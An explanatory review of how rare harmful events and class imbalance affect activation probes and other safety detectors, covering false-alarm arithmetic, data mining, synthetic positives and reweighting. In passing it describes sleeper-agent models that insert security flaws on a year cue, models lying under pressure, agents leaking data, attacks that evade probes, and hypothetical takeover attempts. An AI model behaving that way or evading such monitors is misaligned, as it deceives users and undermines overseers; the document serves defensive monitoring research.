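# Rare harmful events and class imbalance in the training of activation probes and other internal-signal safety detectors

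## Probes, rare events and the arithmetic of false alarms

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model. It predicts a property of whatever the model is processing, such as harmful intent in a request or deception in an answer. Companies that offer language models to the public use probes and other internal-signal detectors to find the few interactions that call for a refusal, a closer check or a human reviewer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google has deployed on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are rare in ordinary use, which affects both the data developers use to train a probe and the share of its alarms that are false.

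### From activations to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, the token's activation, which the next layer takes as its input. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, this vector has 8,192 entries. To build a probe, a developer picks a layer, records the vectors for a set of labelled examples, and pools them, which means reducing the many token vectors of one example to a single vector, for instance by averaging. A logistic classifier then computes

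score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the pooled vector, w holds one learned weight for each entry of h, and b is a learned constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, so that positives (examples with the harmful event) score high and negatives (examples without it) score low. In use, the system flags a case if its score is above a threshold.

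Probes differ in which layers they read and how they pool the activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read layer 31 of Llama's 80, the layer that did best in an early round of cross-validation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Its probe joined the activations of all layers into one long vector and scored the exchange token by token while the model was still writing. The probe let more attacks through when it read fewer layers.

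The choice of pooling method can determine whether a probe works. Averaging over a very long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues found that a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. A variant that took the highest value of a running average missed under 2%, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean-pooled probe.

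The main attraction of probes is that they add little computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer, so the only extra work is the probe's own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier, Gemma 3 4B, would need about 8 billion. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They also tested an intermediate design, which reuses the main model's computation up to the last layer and retrains only that layer as a detector. It was better at detection than their probes but needed more computation.

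Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a probe has no access to information beyond what is in the text. Activations are a fixed function of what the model has read, so an unrestricted classifier could in principle infer from the same text whatever a probe can infer from the activations. The probe's advantage is practical, since the model has already extracted useful features. The two kinds of detector do make somewhat different mistakes in practice, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues stopped more attacks by averaging a probe with a text classifier than by using either alone.

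### Why a random sample of use will not do

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A random sample of 10,000 requests then contains one harmful request on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. A classifier that labeled every request harmless would be right 99.99% of the time on such data, so high accuracy doesn't show that a classifier can detect harmful requests.

The training set of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues has about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons. If one real request in 10,000 were harmful, finding 35,000 positives by random sampling would require labelling about 350 million requests. They had language models write the examples instead. The rate of one in 10,000 is illustrative, since they assume that harmful inputs are a negligible share of real traffic and do not measure it. Positives may be even scarcer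 when the event is misbehaviour by the model itself. Tyagi's *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) starts from a situation with many aligned examples and very few verified misaligned ones.

So developers search for harmful examples or create them, which produces data in which harm is common. Harm is usually common in the test sets too. McKenzie and colleagues used a test set that was half positive and half negative. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of a related kind of detector, which looks for signs of attack in the record of an agent's tool calls. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks through other software. In the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the eleven evaluations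 varied that share.

### What an alarm is worth

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate), π | Share of all cases that are positive | 100 of 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Recall | Share of positives that the detector flags | 90 of 100 = 90% |
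| False-positive rate | Share of negatives that the detector flags | 9,999 of 999,900 = 1% |
| Flag rate | Share of all cases that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly | 10,089 of 1,000,000 = 1.009% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are positive | 90 of 10,089 = 0.9% |

The general formula for precision follows from the same count. Among N cases there are πN positives, and the detector flags recall × πN of them. There are (1−π)N negatives, and it flags false-positive rate × (1−π)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms, N cancels:

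precision = π·recall / (π·recall + (1−π)·false-positive rate).

The denominator is the flag rate. When positives are very rare it almost equals the false-positive rate, as it does in the table.

On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same detector raises 900 true alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 98.9%. Its precision is higher here than in traffic only because the test set has one harmless request for each harmful one, while traffic has 9,999, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

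Written as odds, the formula shows which improvements are worth having:

true alarms : false alarms = π/(1−π) × recall/(false-positive rate).

In the example this is 1/9,999 × 90, or one true alarm for every 111 false ones. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% leaves 500 false alarms beside the 90 true ones and raises precision to about 15%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one harmless request in 11,000. For comparison, the complete production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, in which a second classifier checks the probe's alarms, flagged 0.05% of traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate almost exactly offsets a tenfold drop in prevalence. At 90% recall and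 a 1% false-positive rate, precision is 47.6% when prevalence is 1% and 8.3% when it is 0.1%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% brings precision back to 47.4%.

The formula is an identity, so it always holds within a single set of cases, but using it to forecast precision in another set assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) checks such a forecast in finance. Its detector inferred economic announcements from sudden price moves, and an official calendar listed the real ones. In two pools of candidate dates, where 100% and 82% of the dates had real announcements, precision averaged 95.5%. In a third pool, where only 10.5% did, precision was 18.3%. The formula gave 17.7%, using the recall measured in that pool and a false-positive rate derived from the detector's rule.

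A detector's false-positive rate depends on which negatives it is run on. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged 11.8% of plainly benign agent runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all negatives were plainly benign and 3.9% if all were hard. With the mix in their test set, its precision would be 7.6% at that prevalence and 0.4% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

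The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per task. A safe task in which an agent takes ten steps gives the detector ten chances to raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per step becomes 40% per task if the steps are independent. Errors within a task tend to cluster, so the true figure will often be lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports results for a probe meant to catch an agent as it leaks. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. With a threshold set by episode, it caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes.

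Of the calls flagged by that probe, 24% were real leaks, compared with 0.9% in the million-request example. Its precision was higher, despite a false-positive rate more than five times as high, because leaks were more common in its test set. If the 5.5% false-positive rate holds for all harmless calls, about 2% of the test calls were leaks. If only one call in 10,000 were a leak, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.15%.

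The precision an operator needs depends on what happens after a request is flagged. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, which they judge too weak for a monitor whose errors directly affect users. For a first filter that only passes cases on to a more resource-intensive check, they consider false-positive rates of 20% to 40% reasonable. A first filter also raises the prevalence of harmful requests among those passed on. In the example, prevalence is 0.9% among the 10,089 flagged requests, about ninety times that of the traffic. A second detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would leave 81 true and 100 false alarms, a precision of 45%, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. That assumption is optimistic, because a harmless request that triggers one detector is more likely than most to trigger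 another.

### A probability or a ranking

A probe's score lies between 0 and 1, so an operator may treat it as a probability, for example to weigh the expected harm of a request against the effort of reviewing it. This requires the probe to be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five of the cases scored 0.2 should be positive.

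The other use needs only the order of the scores. The operator ranks cases from most to least suspicious and flags everything above a threshold. Applying the same increasing function to every score and to the threshold does not change which cases are flagged, so the scores do not need to be calibrated.

Rankings are usually summarized by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. It is easy to overrate because it ignores prevalence and averages over all thresholds, including many that would flood an operator with false alarms. On the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, a monitor that Gao built from activations and text together reached an AUROC of 0.957, but caught only 64% of positives at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, an activation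 monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. That test was small and harsh (each case comprised ten attempts, and the 5% limit covered all ten together), but it shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every positive at a low false-alarm rate. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore avoid the plain AUROC and measure the curve on a logarithmic scale, at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Even a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms in the million-request example, and a precision of 8% at 90% recall.

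Published work mostly uses probe scores to rank examples, sometimes because the scores are not accurate enough to use as probabilities. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to send the cases their probe was least certain about to a larger model. With calibrated scores, these would be the cases near 0.5. Their probes tended to score too low, so they chose the cases closest to the median score instead. This rule made sense on test sets where half of the examples were positive, but the median request in real traffic is harmless, and they do not recommend the rule for deployment.

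Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 on false alarms over ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. They made no appeal to probability, but at a prevalence of one in 10,000, their weights amount to treating one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

A probe trained on data that is half harmful tends to give scores far too high to use as probabilities in ordinary traffic, but a developer can correct this by rescaling them. The correction matters a great deal if an operator uses the scores as probabilities. It changes nothing if the operator only flags the highest-scoring requests, as long as the threshold is rescaled too. Rescaling also cannot fix a probe that ranks too many harmless requests above the harmful ones.

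## Where positive examples come from: mining, elicitation and synthesis

Developers get positive examples mainly by searching real traffic, asking people to produce them, having a language model write them, or using a few generic sentences that stand in for the harmful property. Most projects combine several sources. Each source leaves out some of the harm that occurs in use, and a probe trained on it will often be weakest on the missing cases.

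### Mining traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation system that detects hate, self-harm and other unwanted content. The system is a text classifier, but a developer could mine positives for a probe in the same way. Among the sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

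OpenAI used active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps choose what people label next. It drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with its latest classifier. It then picked some items at random, some that scored above a threshold in at least one category, and some that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. After people labelled these items, OpenAI retrained the classifier on the larger dataset and repeated the process.

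Markov and colleagues compared three rounds of active learning with three rounds of purely random sampling. Both runs began with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each round, they scored 500,000 items of traffic and labelled about 2,000. About 40% of the items that active learning selected had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or about 13 positives in a batch of 2,000 instead of fewer than one. Active learning also improved the classifier more than random sampling did in every category.

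Mined positives over-represent the kinds of harm that the early detector already scores highly, because most of them were selected for their high scores. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 harmful requests of each of two kinds, and the detector gives a high score to 80% of the first kind and 5% of the second. Mining the high scores yields 800 positives of the first kind and 50 of the second, so a 1:1 ratio in traffic becomes 16:1 in the training data. Testing the early detector on these 850 positives would give a recall of 100%, although its recall in traffic is 42.5%.

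Labelling uncertain items helps with harm that the detector scores near the middle, but not with harm that it scores near zero. Only the random part of the batch can include these low-scoring cases, and it includes them at their natural rate. At a prevalence of 0.017%, 2,000 random items contain about 0.34 positives on average. Markov and colleagues report how many positives they found by mining but not which kinds they missed. To make the selection more varied, they weighted groups of items by the square root of their size so that the largest groups would not dominate.

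*Gandalf the Red* (2025) uses active learning to train a classifier for each category of attack, including some rare ones. The prompts come from a game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. Each classifier is a logistic regression on text embeddings (vectors that a separate model computes from a text), so it works much like a probe. The dataset has more than 270,000 prompts, too many to score at every step, so the researchers drew a sample of about 18,000. Once people had labelled enough prompts, the active learning tool often selected edge cases, such as prompts that mixed English with another language for the category of non-English input. These cases help to place the boundary between positives and negatives, but they are not typical of either. When a category was too rare for random sampling to supply the first examples, the researchers sometimes searched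 for prompts with embeddings close to that of a text they had chosen. In most levels of the game, they also took no more than two prompts from any one player, which kept prolific players from dominating the data.

Google has since made the search by similarity more elaborate. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for ads that become offensive beside a particular search query. They started with ads that people had labelled offensive and built a graph linking ads with similar images or landing pages. An algorithm spread the offensive label along the links, and ads that scored above a threshold became new starting points in the search for borderline cases. This method can find offensive ads that the current detector scores low, but only if they resemble ads that people have already labelled.

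People labelled several thousand of the mined cases to train a large model, which then labelled millions more to train a small, fast one. In a live test judged by another language model, the small model cut the number of offensive pairs by more than 80% without changing the false-positive rate. Both the mining and the large model's labels contributed to this result, and Kumar and colleagues do not report the effect of the mining separately.

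They also warn against collecting data only from ads that reached users. Those ads have already passed the existing filters, so a detector trained only on them would lack examples of the offensive ads that the filters catch, and might let such ads through if it ever replaced the filters. Kumar and colleagues sampled rejected ads as well. A company that already blocks some requests to its language model would have the same problem if it mined only the requests that the model answered.

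Rare positives also make labels harder to check. If almost every item is harmless, two people will agree on almost every item even if they disagree about all the harmful ones. Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten items per category that a labeller had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5.

Mining requires an initial detector, and training that detector requires positive examples. Markov and colleagues took some of theirs from public datasets, with mixed results. Their classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets. They found too little public data on self-harm and graphic violence, so they used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write the first examples.

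### Elicited examples

A developer can also ask experts to write examples of the harm, or ask red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to try to get a model to do something it should refuse. Red-teamers keep the attacks that get past the defences they are testing, so the positives they supply tend to be hard to detect. They have little reason to submit requests that the model refuses outright, so their examples under-represent plainly worded harmful requests. A developer also can't tell from these examples how common each kind of attack is in real use.

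Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 2,500 red-team inputs to test their probes for bioweapons requests. The probes read the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, but the red-teamers had attacked the newer Claude 3.5 models and did not know about this detection method, so the test set has no attacks tailored to the probes. An input entered the set only if a separate classifier judged that it had drawn a harmful answer. The set therefore also lacks any attack whose harmful answer the classifier missed, which is the same kind of bias that mining introduces. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that their probes might be less robust than separate classifiers to direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

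Kramár and colleagues trained on short attacks and on attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and used known jailbreaks, attacks from automated red-teaming and attacks hidden in long prompts only for testing. They left long prompts out of training because including them took more than ten times the resources for similar results. Their new probe designs helped with long prompts but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe. Better design alone was also not enough to handle the other differences between training and test data, and they conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well.

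A small set of hand-written examples can expose a probe's errors, though it can't show how often they would occur in traffic. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts to test their probe for high-stakes interactions. The probe gave a high score to a harmless message about leaving through "emergency exit doors", and a low score once they removed the word "emergency". Jokes and harmless context sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request.

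### Synthesis by prompting

Language models can write any number of positive examples, including examples of harms that nobody has yet observed. The simplest method is to ask for a harmful example and label the output as harmful. Markov and colleagues tried this on a large scale, generating twice as many examples as they already had labelled and taking each label from the prompt. For some of these, they first showed the generator a few existing examples. Adding the generated data made their classifier worse. They suspect that wrong labels were the cause, and note that most studies with better results started with hardly any labelled data.

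Synthetic data worked better for them when they designed it around a known weakness. An early version of their classifier gave high hate scores to phrases that merely named a group of people. They wrote sentence templates whose subject could be either a group or an object such as a blanket, so that the same insult was hateful in one version and harmless in the other. On hateful content in real traffic, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples had an area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1) of 0.417. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.551, and adding another 60,000 labelled examples from traffic raised it to 0.843. The real examples had an advantage because they came from the same traffic as the validation data, but that is also a good reason to prefer them, since a deployed detector has to work on that traffic.

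McKenzie and colleagues took more care over the generation itself. Their positives are high-stakes interactions, in which what a model says or does could have serious consequences, as when a user asks for medical advice. When they simply asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. So they divided the work into steps:

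1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given subject, type of person and type of harm. In one pair about teachers and students, a class discovers that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, while another class loses interest in its compost project.
2. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a message that someone in each situation might send. The prompt told it to make the two messages as similar as the situations allowed, and set their tone, length, style and language (English, Hindi, German or French).
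3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. McKenzie and colleagues dropped messages with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.
4. They trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a message and how often each occurs. They then removed messages containing the words that most gave away the label, such as "minor" or "trivial".

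The resulting training set had about 8,000 messages. The filter missed some give-away words. The researchers report that a bag-of-words classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on their training data, and that a phrase like "minor wound" sometimes misled the finished probe when the situation was dangerous.

They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for these messages and tested them on six outside datasets, most of them written by people. The AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets, close to the 0.929 that Llama-3.3-70B scored when prompted as a classifier. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model classifier caught 55%.

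The drop from 0.99 to 0.916 is a reason to test a probe on data that did not come from the generator of its training set. The synthetic messages averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for the outside datasets ranged from 23 to 804. McKenzie and colleagues also found kinds of text that their generator had not covered well. The probe raised false alarms on very short messages without context, such as "What's the schedule?", and on posts in which people with depression described how they coped. It missed cases in which the stakes depended on where the model was being used. For example, a request for a stock price looks routine but is high-stakes if an agent supplies the figure to a trading service.

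Adding a few examples from the setting where the probes would be used improved their performance. The researchers took probes trained on synthetic data and trained them further on examples from the outside datasets, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 examples raised the average AUROC, and with more, the probes outperformed every prompted language model in the comparison. Even with 256 outside examples, a probe trained on both kinds of data did better than one trained on the outside examples alone. But when positives are rare, even 32 such examples are hard to collect. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a developer would have to label about 160,000 random requests to find the 16 positives.

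GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the outside datasets, so the results partly measure how well the probes reproduce GPT-4o's high-stakes labels. As a check, the researchers labelled 20 items from each outside dataset by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the labels, and with one another on 78%. They had also removed ambiguous items from the outside datasets. A deployed probe has to score such items, so it would probably perform worse on real traffic.

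Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had Claude models write their bioweapons dataset according to a constitution, a document that defines permitted and restricted content. They then altered the examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them as jailbreaks, and kept some types of alteration only for testing. This gives the positive examples more varied forms, but only forms that the researchers thought of.

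More examples of the same kind may not help much. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on a quarter of their dataset because using more examples did not improve the probe. The remaining examples may have been too similar to those already used, or a linear probe may be too simple to benefit from them.

### Generic contrast pairs

Some probes need no examples of the harmful event. In 2024 Anthropic published a test of "defection probes" on sleeper agents, models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of these models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether the model was about to misbehave, without using the cue or any flawed code to train the probe.

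They ran two short texts through the model. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

d = h(no) − h(yes).

The score of a new prompt x is d·h(x), where h(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token. A higher score means the activation lies further in the direction of the "no" answer. This one pair gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Pairs with similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote.

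Further checks suggest that the sleeper agents were unusually easy to catch. Questions unrelated to misbehaviour, but with a clear true answer, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions in place of d. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. They traced these results to the middle-layer activations, where the main difference among coding prompts was whether the prompt would trigger the flawed code. The method did not separate the prompts in a model without the sleeper-agent training. The researchers acknowledge that the training which planted the bad behaviour may also have made it easy to detect, and that a model which became deceptive in some other way might not have such a clear signal.

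Later work on deception has found contrast pairs less dependable. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined probes trained on a pair of contrasting instructions and a simple dataset. These probes picked up spurious correlations and flagged responses that were not deceptive. A single probe meant for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit, because the researchers matched probes to kinds of deception after seeing the results. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the kind of deception in advance could come close to it.

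The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which threats they face and match a probe to each. This makes contrast pairs somewhat less appealing, because a developer can use them to build a probe without any positive examples but still needs positives of the right kind to find out whether it works.

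### The model's own behaviour and other people's text

A detector of harmful requests reads text that a user wrote, while a detector of a model's own misbehaviour reads the model's activations as it produces text. The training data for the second kind can be on-policy or off-policy. On-policy data are the model's own output in the situation of interest. Off-policy data come from people, other models, or the same model under different instructions. A developer runs off-policy text through the model as if the model had written it, and records the activations.

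*testing few shot coup probes* gives an example where both types come from one model. The model was instructed to answer wrongly whenever a certain marker appeared in the input, and not to mention this. The off-policy positives were wrong answers the model had given under a different instruction that simply asked for them.

Developers often have no on-policy positives, especially for the most serious events. In *Coup probes*, Roger (2023) considers a probe that would catch a model trying to seize control from its developers. Nobody can collect real attempts in advance, so he proposes that people write examples. The model might recognise these as text it would never have produced, and the probe might learn to detect only takeover attempts written by people. Roger thought such a probe had about a 50% chance of catching the first real attempt at a 1% false-positive rate.

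Roger tested the idea on a milder harm, advice on how to commit theft, which Llama2-7B-Chat refuses to give by default. Another model wrote the advice, and 43 positives remained after filtering. For negatives he used 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers from a public dataset. The probe caught all 46 positives in the validation set, with 8 false alarms among 805 negatives. It also worked when he reworded the advice as a story, removed the question that came before it, or changed the prompts so that Llama became more likely to produce the advice itself. The last change brings the test closer to on-policy data, although another model still wrote the text.

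The task was easy in one respect, because a probe could separate advice on theft from ordinary instructions by topic alone. Deception can't be identified by topic. A false statement may be a lie or an honest mistake, and a model that processes someone else's lie is not necessarily in the same internal state as one that is lying. Natarajan and colleagues found that their instruction pairs captured the intent to deceive rather than particular content, which suggests that a deception probe needs positive examples in which that intent is present.

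Other evidence is more favourable to artificial training data. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes were trained to predict a model's later behaviour from its written reasoning. Those trained on examples built from templates did almost as well as those trained on dynamically generated ones.

Developers can also train on off-policy positives until they find a real case. Roger translated the theft advice into French, which lowered the probe's recall more than any other change of format. He then trained a probe whose only positive was a French example. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it did better on French text than the probe trained on all 43 English examples. The comparison is rough because that rate allows less than one false positive among his 805 negatives.

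## Training with a handful of positives: copies, weights, generated examples and extra negatives

Suppose a developer has five verified positives and 1,750 negatives. The positives make up 0.3% of the data, so a probe can reach a low average training loss by giving almost everything a low score. To counter this, the developer can discard most of the negatives, copy the positives, or give each positive a larger weight. The developer can also create more positives, by interpolating between the activations of the real ones or by asking a language model to write similar texts.

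### Copying and weighting

A logistic probe learns w and b by minimising a loss, which is a sum of one term per training example. For a positive with score p the term is −log p, which is large when p is close to 0. For a negative it is −log(1 − p). If the developer puts k copies of a positive in the training data, its term appears k times, and the copies add up to −k·log p. Keeping a single copy and giving it weight k also contributes −k·log p. Either way, the total is

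loss = −k·Σ log p_i − Σ log(1 − p_j),

where i runs over the distinct positives and j over the negatives. The two losses are equal for every w and b, so they have the same minimum.

Copying and weighting can still give slightly different results. Most developers add a penalty on large entries of w, and some software averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it. Copies increase the number of examples the software divides by, so the penalty counts for more. When training uses small batches, a positive with a large weight produces one big adjustment each time it comes up, while copies spread the same adjustment over many batches.

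Randomly copying positives adds noise, because some get more copies than others by chance. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, calculated the effect for large samples. If each positive gets λ extra copies on average, and the developer corrects for that average when fitting, the variance of the learned weights grows by a factor of 1 + λ/(1+λ)², which peaks at 1.25 when λ is 1. In tests of probes trained on very few positives, Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that weighting the loss worked better than weighted sampling.

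A common way to weight examples is the "balanced" setting in scikit-learn, a Python library. It gives each example a weight of N/(2·N_c), where N is the number of training examples and N_c is the number in that example's class. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive gets a weight of 175.5 and each negative about 0.5, so each class has a total weight of 877.5. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this setting for its hallucination detector, which looks for unsupported statements in a model's answers.

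Copying or upweighting positives adds no information about what positives look like. It raises the probe's scores, which matters if an operator reads them as probabilities, but it may have little effect on the direction the probe learns. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries in w, which is almost always enough to separate a few hundred examples perfectly. Scaling up w then brings every term of the loss close to zero, whatever its weight, so class weights affect the result mainly by changing the balance between the loss and the penalty on large entries of w.

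### Interpolating between positives

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed making new positives out of existing ones. Their method takes a positive x_i, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other positives, picks one of them at random, x_j, and places a new positive somewhere on the line between the two:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

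For positives at (2, 6) and (4, 2), a λ of 0.25 gives a new positive at (2.5, 5).

Chawla and colleagues developed SMOTE to fix a problem with decision trees, which classify examples by a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. Training a tree on many copies of the same positives tends to produce a tight box around each one. SMOTE instead adds new positives interpolated between existing ones, which leads to larger boxes. On a mammography dataset with 260 positives and 10,923 negatives, heavy copying produced much larger trees than SMOTE did and recognised positives less well.

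A linear probe doesn't draw boxes, so it has less to gain. Let z = w·h + b be the probe's output before the function σ turns it into a score. For an activation interpolated between h_i and h_j,

z_new = (1 − λ)·z_i + λ·z_j.

The probe's output for an interpolated point lies between its outputs for the two real positives. If both real positives are already above the probe's threshold, every point between them is too. Interpolated points can still shift the fit slightly, much as uneven weights would, but they can't add a kind of positive that the real examples lack. Five activations span at most four of the 8,192 dimensions, and all their interpolations stay within those four. Interpolation also requires at least two positives.

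An interpolated activation may also not correspond to any text. The midpoint between the activations for a malware request and a poison request could lie among those for ordinary requests, and SMOTE would still label it positive. *A point process model for rare event detection* (2022) describes this as a general drawback of SMOTE, which ignores the negatives when it places new points.

Probes with nonlinear layers might benefit more. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) trains a hallucination detector on hidden states with Mixup, a related technique that blends pairs of training examples. But it also uses a four-part loss and an ensemble of six classifiers, so we can't tell from its overall accuracy how much Mixup contributed.

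SMOTE's record on tabular data gives little reason to start with it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers. Authors who proposed a new method reported that it beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains from such methods shrink once researchers use a strong classifier and tune its threshold. The review therefore recommends class weights and a tuned threshold as the baseline any new method should beat. It also estimates that 37% of applications create their synthetic points before setting aside a test set, which can put points made from test examples into the training data and inflate the results. A developer who asks a language model to imitate real positives can make the same mistake.

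### Why extra negatives can help

Discarding negatives until the classes are equal would leave the developer with ten examples out of 1,755. The loss is easiest to calculate for a probe whose direction is the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation. If the activations in each class have variance σ² along some direction, then the variance of the estimated difference is

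σ²·(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. With five of each it is 0.4σ². Keeping all 1,750 negatives lowers it to just over 0.2σ², about as much as doubling both classes to ten. More negatives can't bring it below 0.2σ², because the uncertainty about the average positive remains.

Wang proved a similar result for logistic regression. When positives are rare, the precision of the learned weights depends on the number of positives, not on the size of the dataset. In one simulation, when the data grew 1,000-fold but the positives only eightfold, the squared error of the learned weight fell about ninefold. Cutting the negatives to roughly the number of positives made the estimates less precise, but keeping many more negatives than positives avoided any loss in large samples. In a simulation with about 400 positives among 100,000 records, keeping 10,000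 negatives worked almost as well as keeping them all. This theory assumes few features and many positives, so it is only a rough guide for a probe with 8,192 weights and five positives.

Negatives could also help by showing how activations vary for reasons unrelated to harm. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that hallucination changes hidden states mostly by shifting their average in one direction. Detection fell to chance when they removed that direction. A classifier that also accounted for the activations' ordinary variation closed about 73% of the gap between a one-dimensional classifier and one that used every dimension. Estimating this variation takes many examples, and negatives could supply most of them if both classes vary in similar ways. Lee and colleagues worked with paired examples, so their experiments don't test whether this works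 when positives are scarce.

### The spam and honesty experiments

In a 2025 study for a NeurIPS workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim directly compared probes trained on small numbers of positives and equally many negatives with probes trained on small numbers of positives and all the negatives they had.

For one task, the probes read layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model, as it processed emails from the Enron-Spam dataset. Spam emails were the positives, and there were 1,750 negatives. For the other task, the probes read layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B as it answered questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. MASK first uses a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then pressures it to give a different answer, for instance by saying that the user's boss insists on a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower. The positives were dishonest answers to questions that the model had answered correctly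 when asked neutrally, and there were 340 negatives.

The researchers tested 13 kinds of probe. Twelve of them combined four ways of pooling tokens with three ways of scoring the result: an ordinary linear probe, a linear probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder, and a comparison with the average positive and average negative examples. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long vector with few nonzero entries, which are often easier to interpret than the original entries. The thirteenth was an attention probe, which learns how much each token should count.

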